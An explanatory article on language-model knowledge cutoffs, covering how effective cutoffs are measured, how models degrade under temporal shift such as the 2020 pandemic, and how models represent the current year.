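# Knowledge cutoffs and how language models respond to a crisis that began after their training

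## What is a knowledge cutoff?

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers train a model on text that ends at some date, then keep it in service for months or years without further training. The model has no information about anything that happens after the cutoff, called a post-cutoff event, unless the news reaches it some other way. This is why a model can call a true report of today's news false.

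A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next piece of an enormous amount of text from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The weights store facts as a by-product, because training on thousands of sentences about who governs France, for example, makes the right name the likely next word. Much of the text comes from the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists GPTBot, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them), as one of the company's means of gathering text. All of the text was written before the developer stopped collecting it, so it can't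 supply the model with facts about later events.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on feedback, where people or other models rate its replies and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Anthropic (2026) calls this stage post-training in its description of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company says the model's training data as a whole mixes public web text with private datasets, some user data and synthetic text from other models. Post-training mainly changes how the model behaves, but its material can be newer than the pretraining text, so it also adds a few later facts.

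After training, a model's weights stay fixed, so a model in its second year of service has the same weights it had on its first day. Anthropic promises in *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page for developers, that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change".

That leaves four routes by which newer information can reach a deployed model:

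- The system prompt, meaning instructions and facts, often including today's date, that the operator places before the user's message. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, relay a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app, for a model with a November 2024 cutoff, included a line naming Donald Trump as president and giving his inauguration date of 20 January 2025.
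- The user, who can paste in an article or simply mention what has happened.
- Retrieval and other tools. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers. Other tools might return a clock reading or a row from a database.
- A new training run, which produces different weights and usually a model with a new name.

Only the last of these changes what the model has stored. The others add text to the prompt, but the weights still reflect the world before the cutoff. The added text is gone in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again. Retrieval can also fail in other ways, such as when the system never runs a search.

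### Stated, effective and self-reported cutoffs

People use the word "cutoff" for different dates, which can be years apart. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes. The effective cutoff is the date after which a model's measured knowledge of events drops. A user can also ask the model for its cutoff, but the answer is often the least accurate estimate available.

Even the stated cutoff needs some interpretation. Developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, as Paleka and colleagues point out, and it doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. For some developers, the date covers only pretraining data. Mistral, a French developer, gives no explicit date for its models. Anthropic gives two for most of its own models: a "training data cutoff", and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", through which the model's knowledge is most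 extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists only the July date. Anthropic has also revised its account of Claude Sonnet 4. In mid-2025 it described the model's knowledge as extensive and reliable up to March 2025. A few months later it kept March as the training data cutoff but moved the reliable knowledge cutoff back to January.

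One reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. By the cutoff, an event from two years earlier has appeared in news reports, encyclopedia entries, court filings, retrospectives and texts about other subjects, while an event from the last month has appeared in little besides the first reports. The training data runs up to the cutoff but contains less about the period just before it, and a model recalls a fact reliably only after training on many differently worded mentions of it.

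Old copies of pages cause a second kind of lag. A web crawl from 2024 contains much text that has not changed since 2019, along with outdated copies of pages that have since changed. Cheng and colleagues, cited in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), estimated effective cutoffs from how well open models predict text. They traced the mismatch between these and the stated cutoffs to outdated content in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and to failures in removing duplicates. If the old version of a page appears ten times in the data and the new version once, training favours the old one.

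Training stages with different end dates can also leave a model with some knowledge from after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed. They treat the release date as the firm upper bound on a model's cutoff, since most developers never change a version's weights after release.

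### Measuring the effective cutoff

LLMLagBench is a test that locates a model's effective cutoff without access to its weights. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They kept a question only if nobody could have answered it before the event. Asking who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 qualifies, but asking the date of Rosh Hashanah does not, because the calendar determines it in advance.

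Each model under test gets every question, with an instruction to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer and scores it 0, 1 or 2. To check this grader, two people also scored replies to 500 of the questions. Their agreement with the grader was 0.81 and 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

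The scores, arranged by the date of the event, form a series that should run high and then fall. To find the fall, Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm named PELT, which cuts the series into segments so as to make a penalised cost as small as possible. For shifts in an average, the usual form of that cost is

cost = Σ (score − mean of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

The method adds a cut only if giving the segments on either side their own averages improves the fit by more than the penalty β. The number of cuts isn't fixed in advance, so the method can find several drops in one model.

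| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o is a simpler case than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The measured knowledge of gpt-oss-120b drops ten months before the stated cutoff, and the date the model gives when asked is a further two years off. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop is close to the stated cutoff and supports Anthropic's decision to move the reliable date from March to January.

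The first drop is harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an initial pretraining stage ended in early 2023 and that more limited data followed. Their results give some reason to doubt this. At least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a first drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage within the same eight days. A common cause seems more likely, perhaps that the questions get harder from that point on or that the models share a source of web text that becomes sparser. The later drops vary from model to model, so they are a better guide to where a particular model's knowledge ends.

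A model's size also affects its effective cutoff. Google states the same cutoff, August 2024, for two versions of Gemma 3, but the last measured drop comes in May 2024 for the version with 27 billion weights and in January 2024 for the one with 4 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern, with the last drop in September 2023 for the large version and March 2023 for the small one. This is probably because a small model retains fewer facts overall and loses the thinly covered recent ones first. If so, the effective cutoff depends on what a model retains as well as on its training data.

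The method has known sources of error. Some questions can be answered by a lucky guess, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final. The grader also sometimes gives credit for a plausible wrong answer. For example, a model that says the boxer George Foreman is alive in 2025 may get credit, although he died that March. Neither problem seems to change the estimates much. In one model that Pęzik and colleagues checked, only 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff earned full marks, and the algorithm still found the boundary. Refusals are a more serious complication. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about anything after a declared date, so a drop in scores may partly reflect refusals. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count them separately.

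### From cutoff to retirement

A model's knowledge is already some months old at release, because post-training and testing take time, and it keeps getting older after that. Claude Sonnet 4 is a good example because its dates are on record from cutoff to withdrawal. Pęzik and colleagues give its release date and measured cutoff, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of withdrawn models, gives the rest. The table counts from the end of January 2025 for the stated reliable cutoff and from mid-December 2024 for the measured one.

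| Date | Event | Age by stated cutoff | Age by measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Training data ends | 2 months | 3 months |
| 22 May 2025 | Release | 4 months | 5 months |
| 14 April 2026 | Anthropic announces the retirement | 14 months | 16 months |
| 15 June 2026 | Retirement | 16 months | 18 months |

The model's knowledge was ten months old on average over its time in service, going by the more generous of the two dates. Other models have stayed in service longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose knowledge was reliable to January 2025, retired on 30 November 2026 with knowledge 22 months old. Claude Haiku 3, a small model whose training data ended in August 2023, stayed available until 20 April 2026, when its knowledge was nearly 32 months old. These retirement dates apply to Anthropic's own platforms, and some cloud partners set their own schedules. A model with downloadable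 weights has no retirement date, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

The leading models of late 2026 have more recent knowledge at release than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the company's four latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training data cutoff for Fable 5.2's predecessor, which was released on 1 September. By Anthropic's figures, then, the half-year gap between those two dates for Sonnet 4.5 has closed. LLMLagBench's published results stop with models from 2025, so they can't confirm this, and there is reason to expect a measured cutoff to be somewhat earlier because training data covers the last month thinly.

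OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* states a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported its launch on 3 September, four months later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, gives the newer model's cutoff as 18 May. If that is right, its knowledge was six months old at launch, compared with four months for GPT-6 Astra.

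All of these models will be in use for some time. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, when its knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Older models also stay in use alongside new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable cutoff Anthropic gives as February 2025, was still on the active list after Sonnet 4.5 had been removed. In early December 2026, a business using Haiku 4.5 gets answers based on knowledge 21 months old, while one that has switched to Haiku 5.5 gets answers based on knowledge about five months old.

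## How does a model's knowledge go out of date, and what does a crisis change?

A model whose knowledge is 21 months old can still answer many questions correctly, because much of the world hasn't changed in that time, but it makes mistakes about the parts that have. Researchers call this problem temporal distribution shift, meaning that the text and situations a model handles in use differ from those in its training data because time has passed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on older text and measure how much worse it does on newer text. In ordinary years the decline is gradual. A few of these experiments span early 2020, and in some of them a large part of the decline came within a month or two.

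### Surprisal, perplexity and bits per byte

The most common measure of ageing is how well a model predicts new text. A language model gives a probability p to every possible next word. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

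Suppose a model reads "I forgot my mask" and gives the four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/64, 1/2 and 1/128. Their surprisals are 2, 6, 1 and 7 bits, for a total of 16 bits and an average of 4 per word. Perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, here 2⁴ = 16. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. Bits per byte divides the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The sentence is 16 bytes long, including spaces, so it has 1 bit per byte. This measure is useful for comparing texts of different lengths and models that split text into different pieces.

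A newer model, trained on text from the pandemic, might give "mask" a probability of 1/8. The surprisal of that word would then fall from 7 bits to 3, the perplexity of the sentence from 16 to 8, and the bits per byte to 0.75. Changing the probability of one word halves the perplexity only because the sentence is so short.

### How fast models age in ordinary years

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a model with 287 million weights on text up to September 2017, then tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand for each month. They also trained a control model of the same size on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019 but none of the test documents. They measured the effect of age by comparing the two models' perplexity on the same month's documents. Tracking only the first model's perplexity from month to month would have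 been misleading, because some months have longer documents, which are harder to predict.

| Type of text | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public news archive | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

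The gap grew over the two years on all three types of text. A model with 60% more weights predicted better overall but got worse just as fast, and on both news collections it had fallen behind the smaller control by late 2019. Predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The model did badly on the names of people whose place in the news changed during the test period, such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi.

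Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether this affects question answering. They trained models on news ending in different years and asked each who held various government posts in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. They then gave two models, one of them a year out of date, questions along with the news article that contained the answer. Both scored 0.47 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1. In these tests, outdated training data reduced accuracy only when the model had to recall the answer rather than copy it from the prompt.

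Tasks differ much more than these perplexity figures suggest. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on labelled examples for eight tasks. For each task they varied the gap between the period of the examples and the period of the test, then fitted a straight line to the loss in score. The slope of that line estimates how many points, out of 100, a model loses per year:

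- 7.72 for telling whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet
- 5.46 for naming the publisher of a news article
- 1.38 for summarising news
- 0.96 for telling whether a name in a tweet belongs to a person, an organisation or a place
- 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review from its text

Two of these tasks use tweets, but a model goes out of date eight times as fast on one as on the other. So the rate depends on what the model must do with the text as well as on how quickly the text changes.

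Later work confirms the main pattern. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of text in three large web collections. Each model did best on text from years close to its own, and its loss rose faster on later text than on earlier text. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, asked nine models more than 23,000 questions about notable events. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, when the models' training data ran out. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from more recent data.

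*Time Waits for No One* and *Mind the Gap* tested models that are tiny by current standards, but better models don't necessarily go out of date more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal question answering, cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks from after their release. Scores also don't always fall as the test material becomes more recent. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got worse at predicting citations for more recent papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. The news questions stop at 2020, long before the models' training ended, so that improvement isn't evidence of how the models handle events after the cutoff.

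The way researchers write the questions can also hide ageing. *Test of Time* (2025) gave eight leading models questions that a language model had written from research papers published over 26 months, and found no decline after the cutoffs. Fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers did show a decline. Rewording existing programming problems with a language model also removed a decline that earlier work had found. A test that shows no decline is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is current. A language model also wrote the questions in TiEBe, yet they show a clear drop. My best explanation is that reasoning can help a model answer a question about a paper but not one about who won an election, though neither study tests this.

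### Three kinds of change

A model's task can change over time in three ways. The training data reflects how often each input x (such as a user's message) occurs, written p(x), and which response y is right for that input, written p(y|x).

- **New kinds of input.** Messages appear that had almost no counterpart in the training data, such as questions about a disease nobody had named. Here p(x) was close to zero and no longer is.
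- **New frequencies.** Familiar messages become much more or less common. Here p(x) shifts among inputs that the model already knows.
- **New relations.** The same message now calls for a different response. Here p(y|x) changes.

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) give the standard terms: "real" concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and outputs, and "virtual" drift is a change only in p(x), the distribution of inputs. A model, or the people monitoring it, can often detect virtual drift by looking at the messages for new inputs or changed frequencies, but real drift does not show in the messages themselves.

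In ordinary times all three changes are mostly slow. In the tweets that Luu and colleagues collected from US politicians, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model trained on 2015 tweets to identify the author's party scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, which is about as good as guessing. Further training on unlabelled 2020 tweets raised the score only to 50.8, while training on labelled ones raised it to 78.0. This suggests that the model needed to relearn which party writes what, and that familiarity with the newer language did little by itself. Luu and colleagues consider the two effects hard to separate and don't try to do so.

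The same problem develops more slowly in medicine, where doctors' verdicts on a treatment change as evidence comes in, but the training data still contains a lot of older literature. *Asking For An Old Friend* cites a test of eight models whose accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the current verdict, often because they gave the outdated one.

A crisis can bring all three changes almost at once. Suppose an assistant answers questions from a German company's staff in early 2020, and an employee writes, "I have a slight cough. Should I come to the office?" In January the usual answer is yes, if the employee feels well enough, but by late March it is no. The same question now has a different answer, which is a new relation. Far more people are also asking about coughs, which is a new frequency. Others ask about the *Maskenpflicht*, the requirement to wear a mask, which is a new kind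 of input. An assistant with weights from 2019 might at least respond cautiously to the unfamiliar word, but nothing in the cough question would suggest that the usual answer had become dangerous.

Although the example is invented, a real crisis can change vocabulary that quickly. Justen and colleagues studied reader comments on a large German newspaper's website and counted words that had not appeared there in the year to November 2019. "Corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. "Covid" and "Maskenpflicht" (mask mandate) were not among the 20 most frequent new words in January and February, but appeared 380 and 229 times in March and April.

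### Models trained before the pandemic

The same newspaper comments show how an ageing system performed month by month. The newspaper's moderators had checked every comment and rejected about 6.5%. To predict these decisions, Justen and colleagues trained one program on comments posted before the test period and a control program on an equal number of comments spread over the whole 20 months. The table gives their F1 scores.

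| Month | Control | Trained on earlier comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap nearly tripled between February and March and stayed wide. The control also got worse, so the comments were probably harder to judge in general. Only a third of the control's training data came from the test period. These programs are also much simpler than language models. They work from counts of 3,000 common words and word pairs, so they can't use a word that wasn't in their training data.

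A language model can show the same sudden drop, however. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, tested programs that sort tweets about vaccines into positive, neutral and negative. Some used simple word statistics and others used BERT, a language model from 2018. In early 2020, both kinds fell about 20% below their initial performance, after returning to that level only a few months before. BERT scored higher than the simpler programs but lost a similar share of its performance.

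To find out how this would have affected someone tracking public opinion, such as a health agency, Müller and Salathé compared a program trained in August 2018 and never updated with one retrained every 90 days. The retrained program showed support for vaccines falling from mid-2019 and dropping further in 2020, during the pandemic. The version of the old program based on word statistics showed none of this decline, and by the end it overestimated support by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The BERT version made the same kind of error, but a smaller one.

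The effect on prediction looks much milder. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a model on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019 and then made an updated version every three months. They tested every version on separate tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021, using pseudo-perplexity, a variant of perplexity for models that fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. The 2019 model's pseudo-perplexity rose only from 4.82 in the first quarter of 2020 to 4.94 in the second, when much of the world was in lockdown, and reached 5.36 by the end of 2021.

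It's better to compare the old model with an up-to-date one on the same tweets, as Mind the Gap does. The 2019 model was 6.7% worse than the up-to-date model in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.2% worse in the second. The gap grew by less in every later quarter and reached 20% only after two years. So the start of the pandemic is visible in the averages, but only as a rise of 4.5 points. Some of the gap also arises because the updated models had seen more tweets in total.

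Individual words show the change more clearly. Loureiro and colleagues gave each version the sentence "I keep forgetting to bring a" with the last word missing. For the version with data up to March 2020, the three most likely words were "bag", "purse" and "charger". "Mask" came first for the next two versions, but dropped out of the top three in the version with data to the end of 2020, although the pandemic was still going on. The most recent text can therefore make a model give too much weight to the news of one season, or too little.

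Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2022), in *RobBERT-2022*, found the opposite combination, a large rise in perplexity with hardly any loss on a pandemic task. Their 2019 Dutch model had a pseudo-perplexity of 7.76 on web text from that year and 35.9 on a collection from 2022. Further training on the newer collection reduced the second figure to 8.20. The passage of time does not explain the whole difference, because the newer collection keeps documents whole, while the older one shuffled their lines. In classifying tweets about Belgium's COVID-19 measures, the old version got 73% right and the updated one 75%. Both learned this task from labelled examples about the pandemic, which probably made up for much of what the old version lacked.

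### A model that stops in 1930

These tests cover a few years at most. To test longer periods, researchers have begun training models only on historical text, so that all later events fall after the cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on English text from before 1931. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day", calculated talkie's surprisal for each in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rises after the cutoff, most strongly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

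Average surprisal in bits per byte rises with unfamiliar vocabulary as well as with unexpected events, so the measurement can't show that the world became steadily harder to foresee for about 30 years and then stopped getting stranger. "The King has given up his throne to marry" reports something extraordinary in words that a reader in 1930 knew. "The company has released new software" reports something routine, but talkie would give the last word a very low probability. The plateau might mean only that descriptions of events from 1970 onwards contain about as many unfamiliar terms as those from the 1960s.

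Later text in the training data could also have shaped the curve, since old books can carry modern introductions and library records can give wrong dates. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for such text but report that talkie can still recall some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This would lower its surprisal for events of the 1940s in particular, which might partly explain why the steepest rise comes later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests historical models with questions about 2,344 dated events, adds that a failure to recall later events is evidence of a clean cutoff only if the model can recall earlier ones.

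Dividing the model's surprisal by a modern model's surprisal on the same text improves the measurement by helping to correct for passages that are hard for both. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does this for a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, using histories that narrate events year by year on both sides of that date. The correction doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the ratio also rises after 1840, by 9% to 20%, for several other models of older text, whether or not their training data ends there. One of these was trained on a collection that contained the test work. Levine and colleagues have a modern counterpart to talkie, with the same design but trained on web text, that could be used for this comparison, but their chart of events shows only talkie.

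Talkie's answers in conversation are easier to interpret than its averages, although they are only anecdotes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model's prediction that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", along with its warning that a spark could still set Europe alight. A forecast like this doesn't show whether a model would reject a true report of the war's outbreak, and surprisal alone doesn't either.

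### What an average hides

Perplexity gives every word the same weight, and most words in a report of a crisis are ordinary. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore looked separately at 287 words that were common in their 2018–2019 news articles but absent or at least five times rarer in the training data. Examples are "Novichok", the nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal, and "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's new prime minister.

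| Words in the test articles | Perplexity of the older model |
|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 |
| All uses of the new words | 109.73 |
| First use in an article | 694.95 |
| Second use, with the first still in the model's context | 75.95 |
| Second use, with the first no longer in its context | 2,719.25 |

The model predicted a new word far better once the word had appeared earlier in the text, since it could then copy it. It predicted the word very poorly when it had not yet appeared, but this is not visible in the overall perplexity of 22.45, which was only 6% above the control's. Averages can also obscure improvements. When the model kept learning from the test articles as they came in, its perplexity on the new words fell by 40%, while its overall perplexity fell by just 1%.

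Failing to predict one word barely changes a model's perplexity on an article, even when that word is the whole answer to a user's question, such as who is now in charge of a country. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 22.45, or about 4.5 bits per word, on a 1,000-word article about a coup. If it gave the new leader's name a probability of one in a million, a surprisal of about 20 bits, the average would rise by roughly 0.015 bits and the perplexity would rise to 22.69, an increase of 1%.

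## Does a model know how much time has passed?

A model can partly make up for outdated knowledge by considering how old that knowledge is. For example, it could warn a user that a minister may have left office since its cutoff, or run a search before answering. To do this it needs today's date, which its fixed weights can't supply. Training gives it only a default year, which it assumes when the prompt gives no date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have two such defaults, and that changing one often leaves the other unchanged. All the evidence on this question comes from experiments rather than a real crisis.

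### Two tests of the current year

The first test never asks for the date. The researchers, at Stanford University, give a model the words "In 1960 there" and record the probabilities of the next word. They count "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They then repeat this for other years. The associative year is the first year y for which

p(was, were | "In y there") < p(is, are, will | "In y there")

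People write "in 1960 there was" and "in 2050 there will", so the year at which the model switches from "was" to "will" shows where its present begins. Other wordings gave a similar switch, including sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019".

The second test uses ten prompts that ask for the year directly, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The average of the ten answers, rounded to a whole year, is the declared year.

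Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the first test on 13 base models, which have only been pretrained. The associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, whose result was January 2029. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average.

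Cheng and colleagues' text-prediction method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair to this older method, which is meant to detect the effect of outdated copies of pages.

### When each year appears in training

OLMo 2 is useful for this research because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and copies of the model from different points in training. Pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected material. Between the two stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model, which has 1 billion weights, and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Both stayed about the same through post-training. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in samples of the training text gives 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The associative year therefore seems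 to come largely from how often years and tenses occur together.

The declared year becomes consistent much later. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. The probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

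To find out what caused this, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they left out every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but the year it gave was 2021. When they added a constant to every year in the examples, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. Fine-tuning thus seems to teach the model to answer such questions consistently, and the years in the examples seem to largely determine which year it gives.

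### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Two defaults that usually agree could still come from a single internal estimate of the date. To test this, the researchers gave the larger OLMo 2 model prompts such as "In 1960, there" and replaced one component of its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, with the value from a prompt about a different year, such as 2050. If the model uses that component to distinguish past years from future ones, the predicted verb should change to match the substituted year.

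They found such a component in layers 4 to 22 of the network, at the last piece of the year. Replacing a randomly chosen component gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the same share in which the tense was not supposed to change. This process resembles how models recall facts. To complete "The capital of France is", a model uses the words that name France to look up its capital, and here it uses the digits of the year to look up a tense.

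To study the declared year, the researchers switched off parts of the network for one word at a time and measured how much the answer changed. In the associative test, the year in the prompt again had the most influence. In the declarative test, the first word of the prompt often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time. The rest of the pattern differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

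This evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes from one model, and switching off whole parts of the network may be too crude a method to find a consistent mechanism for the declared year, if one exists. The attempts to change the two years are more convincing because they show directly that one can change without the other.

### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues first tried giving the current year in a system prompt, as operators do in practice. They tested every year from 1900 to 2250 on the smaller OLMo 2 model. After fine-tuning with a dated system prompt, the model's declared year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

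They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years, as described above, and editing the weights directly. The table shows the associative year after each attempt for eight target years.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
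| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

The system prompt and the fine-tuning both brought the declared year to within a year of each of the eight targets. The weight edit in the last column worked well for the associative year but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. A different edit, aimed at the declared year, hit all eight targets and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. The researchers made each edit separately, so their results don't show whether both edits would work in the same model.

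The system prompt worked for only 1.7% of the target years (six of 351), but it is probably more useful than that for an ageing model. All six must be between 2019 and 2030, because the associative year never left that range under any prompt. The prompt therefore worked about half the time for dates near the model's own, and operators need only such dates, since they rarely run a model for more than a few years. Fine-tuning also did much better when the target was in the near future than in the past, although the switch between tenses became less clean.

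Results for other models vary widely. With a dated system prompt, the declared year was right every time for both the 9-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The associative year matched in 1.1% of cases for the smaller version and 53.3% for the larger, the highest figure for any model tested. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights did better on the associative year (39.9%) than on the declared one (23.1%). Size therefore doesn't predict the outcome in any simple way. Nobody has published results of this test for the leading closed models.

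### What this means for a model with a dated prompt

A model whose system prompt includes the date will usually give the right year when asked, but this is a poor test of whether it knows how much time has passed, because it can copy the answer from the prompt. Its choice of tense may still follow the pretraining data. In December 2026, an older model might write that an election held that summer "will" take place, even with the correct date in its prompt.

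That prediction is close to what the experiment measured, which was one verb after a three-word prompt. Concluding that the same model would treat a report from 2026 as fiction or as an error is a much bigger step, and Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test it. They do mention a related incident from November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 disputed that the year was 2025, but one incident isn't enough to show that verb tense played a part.

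Their other tests cast some doubt on whether the associative year works as a general clock. They gave OLMo 2 models phrases that named an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026 and the training data ended in 2023, yet the models favoured the past tense. They also asked for the latest holder of 18 titles and offices that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%, so a model's answer about the "latest" event can be out of date even by the standard of its own training data. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time.

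### Claims of knowledge

Besides the date, a model needs to know what it doesn't know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with a benchmark named FinDendro. They were interested in backtesting, where a researcher asks a model to "predict" past stock prices to see how good its forecasts are, which only works if the model doesn't already know the prices.

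FinDendro contains 2,226 US facts dated from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices of 50 large companies, and interest rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. One prompt asks the model to choose the value from several options. Another lists each option twice, once with a statement that the model knows the value and once with a statement that it is guessing, so the answer includes a claim about the model's own knowledge.

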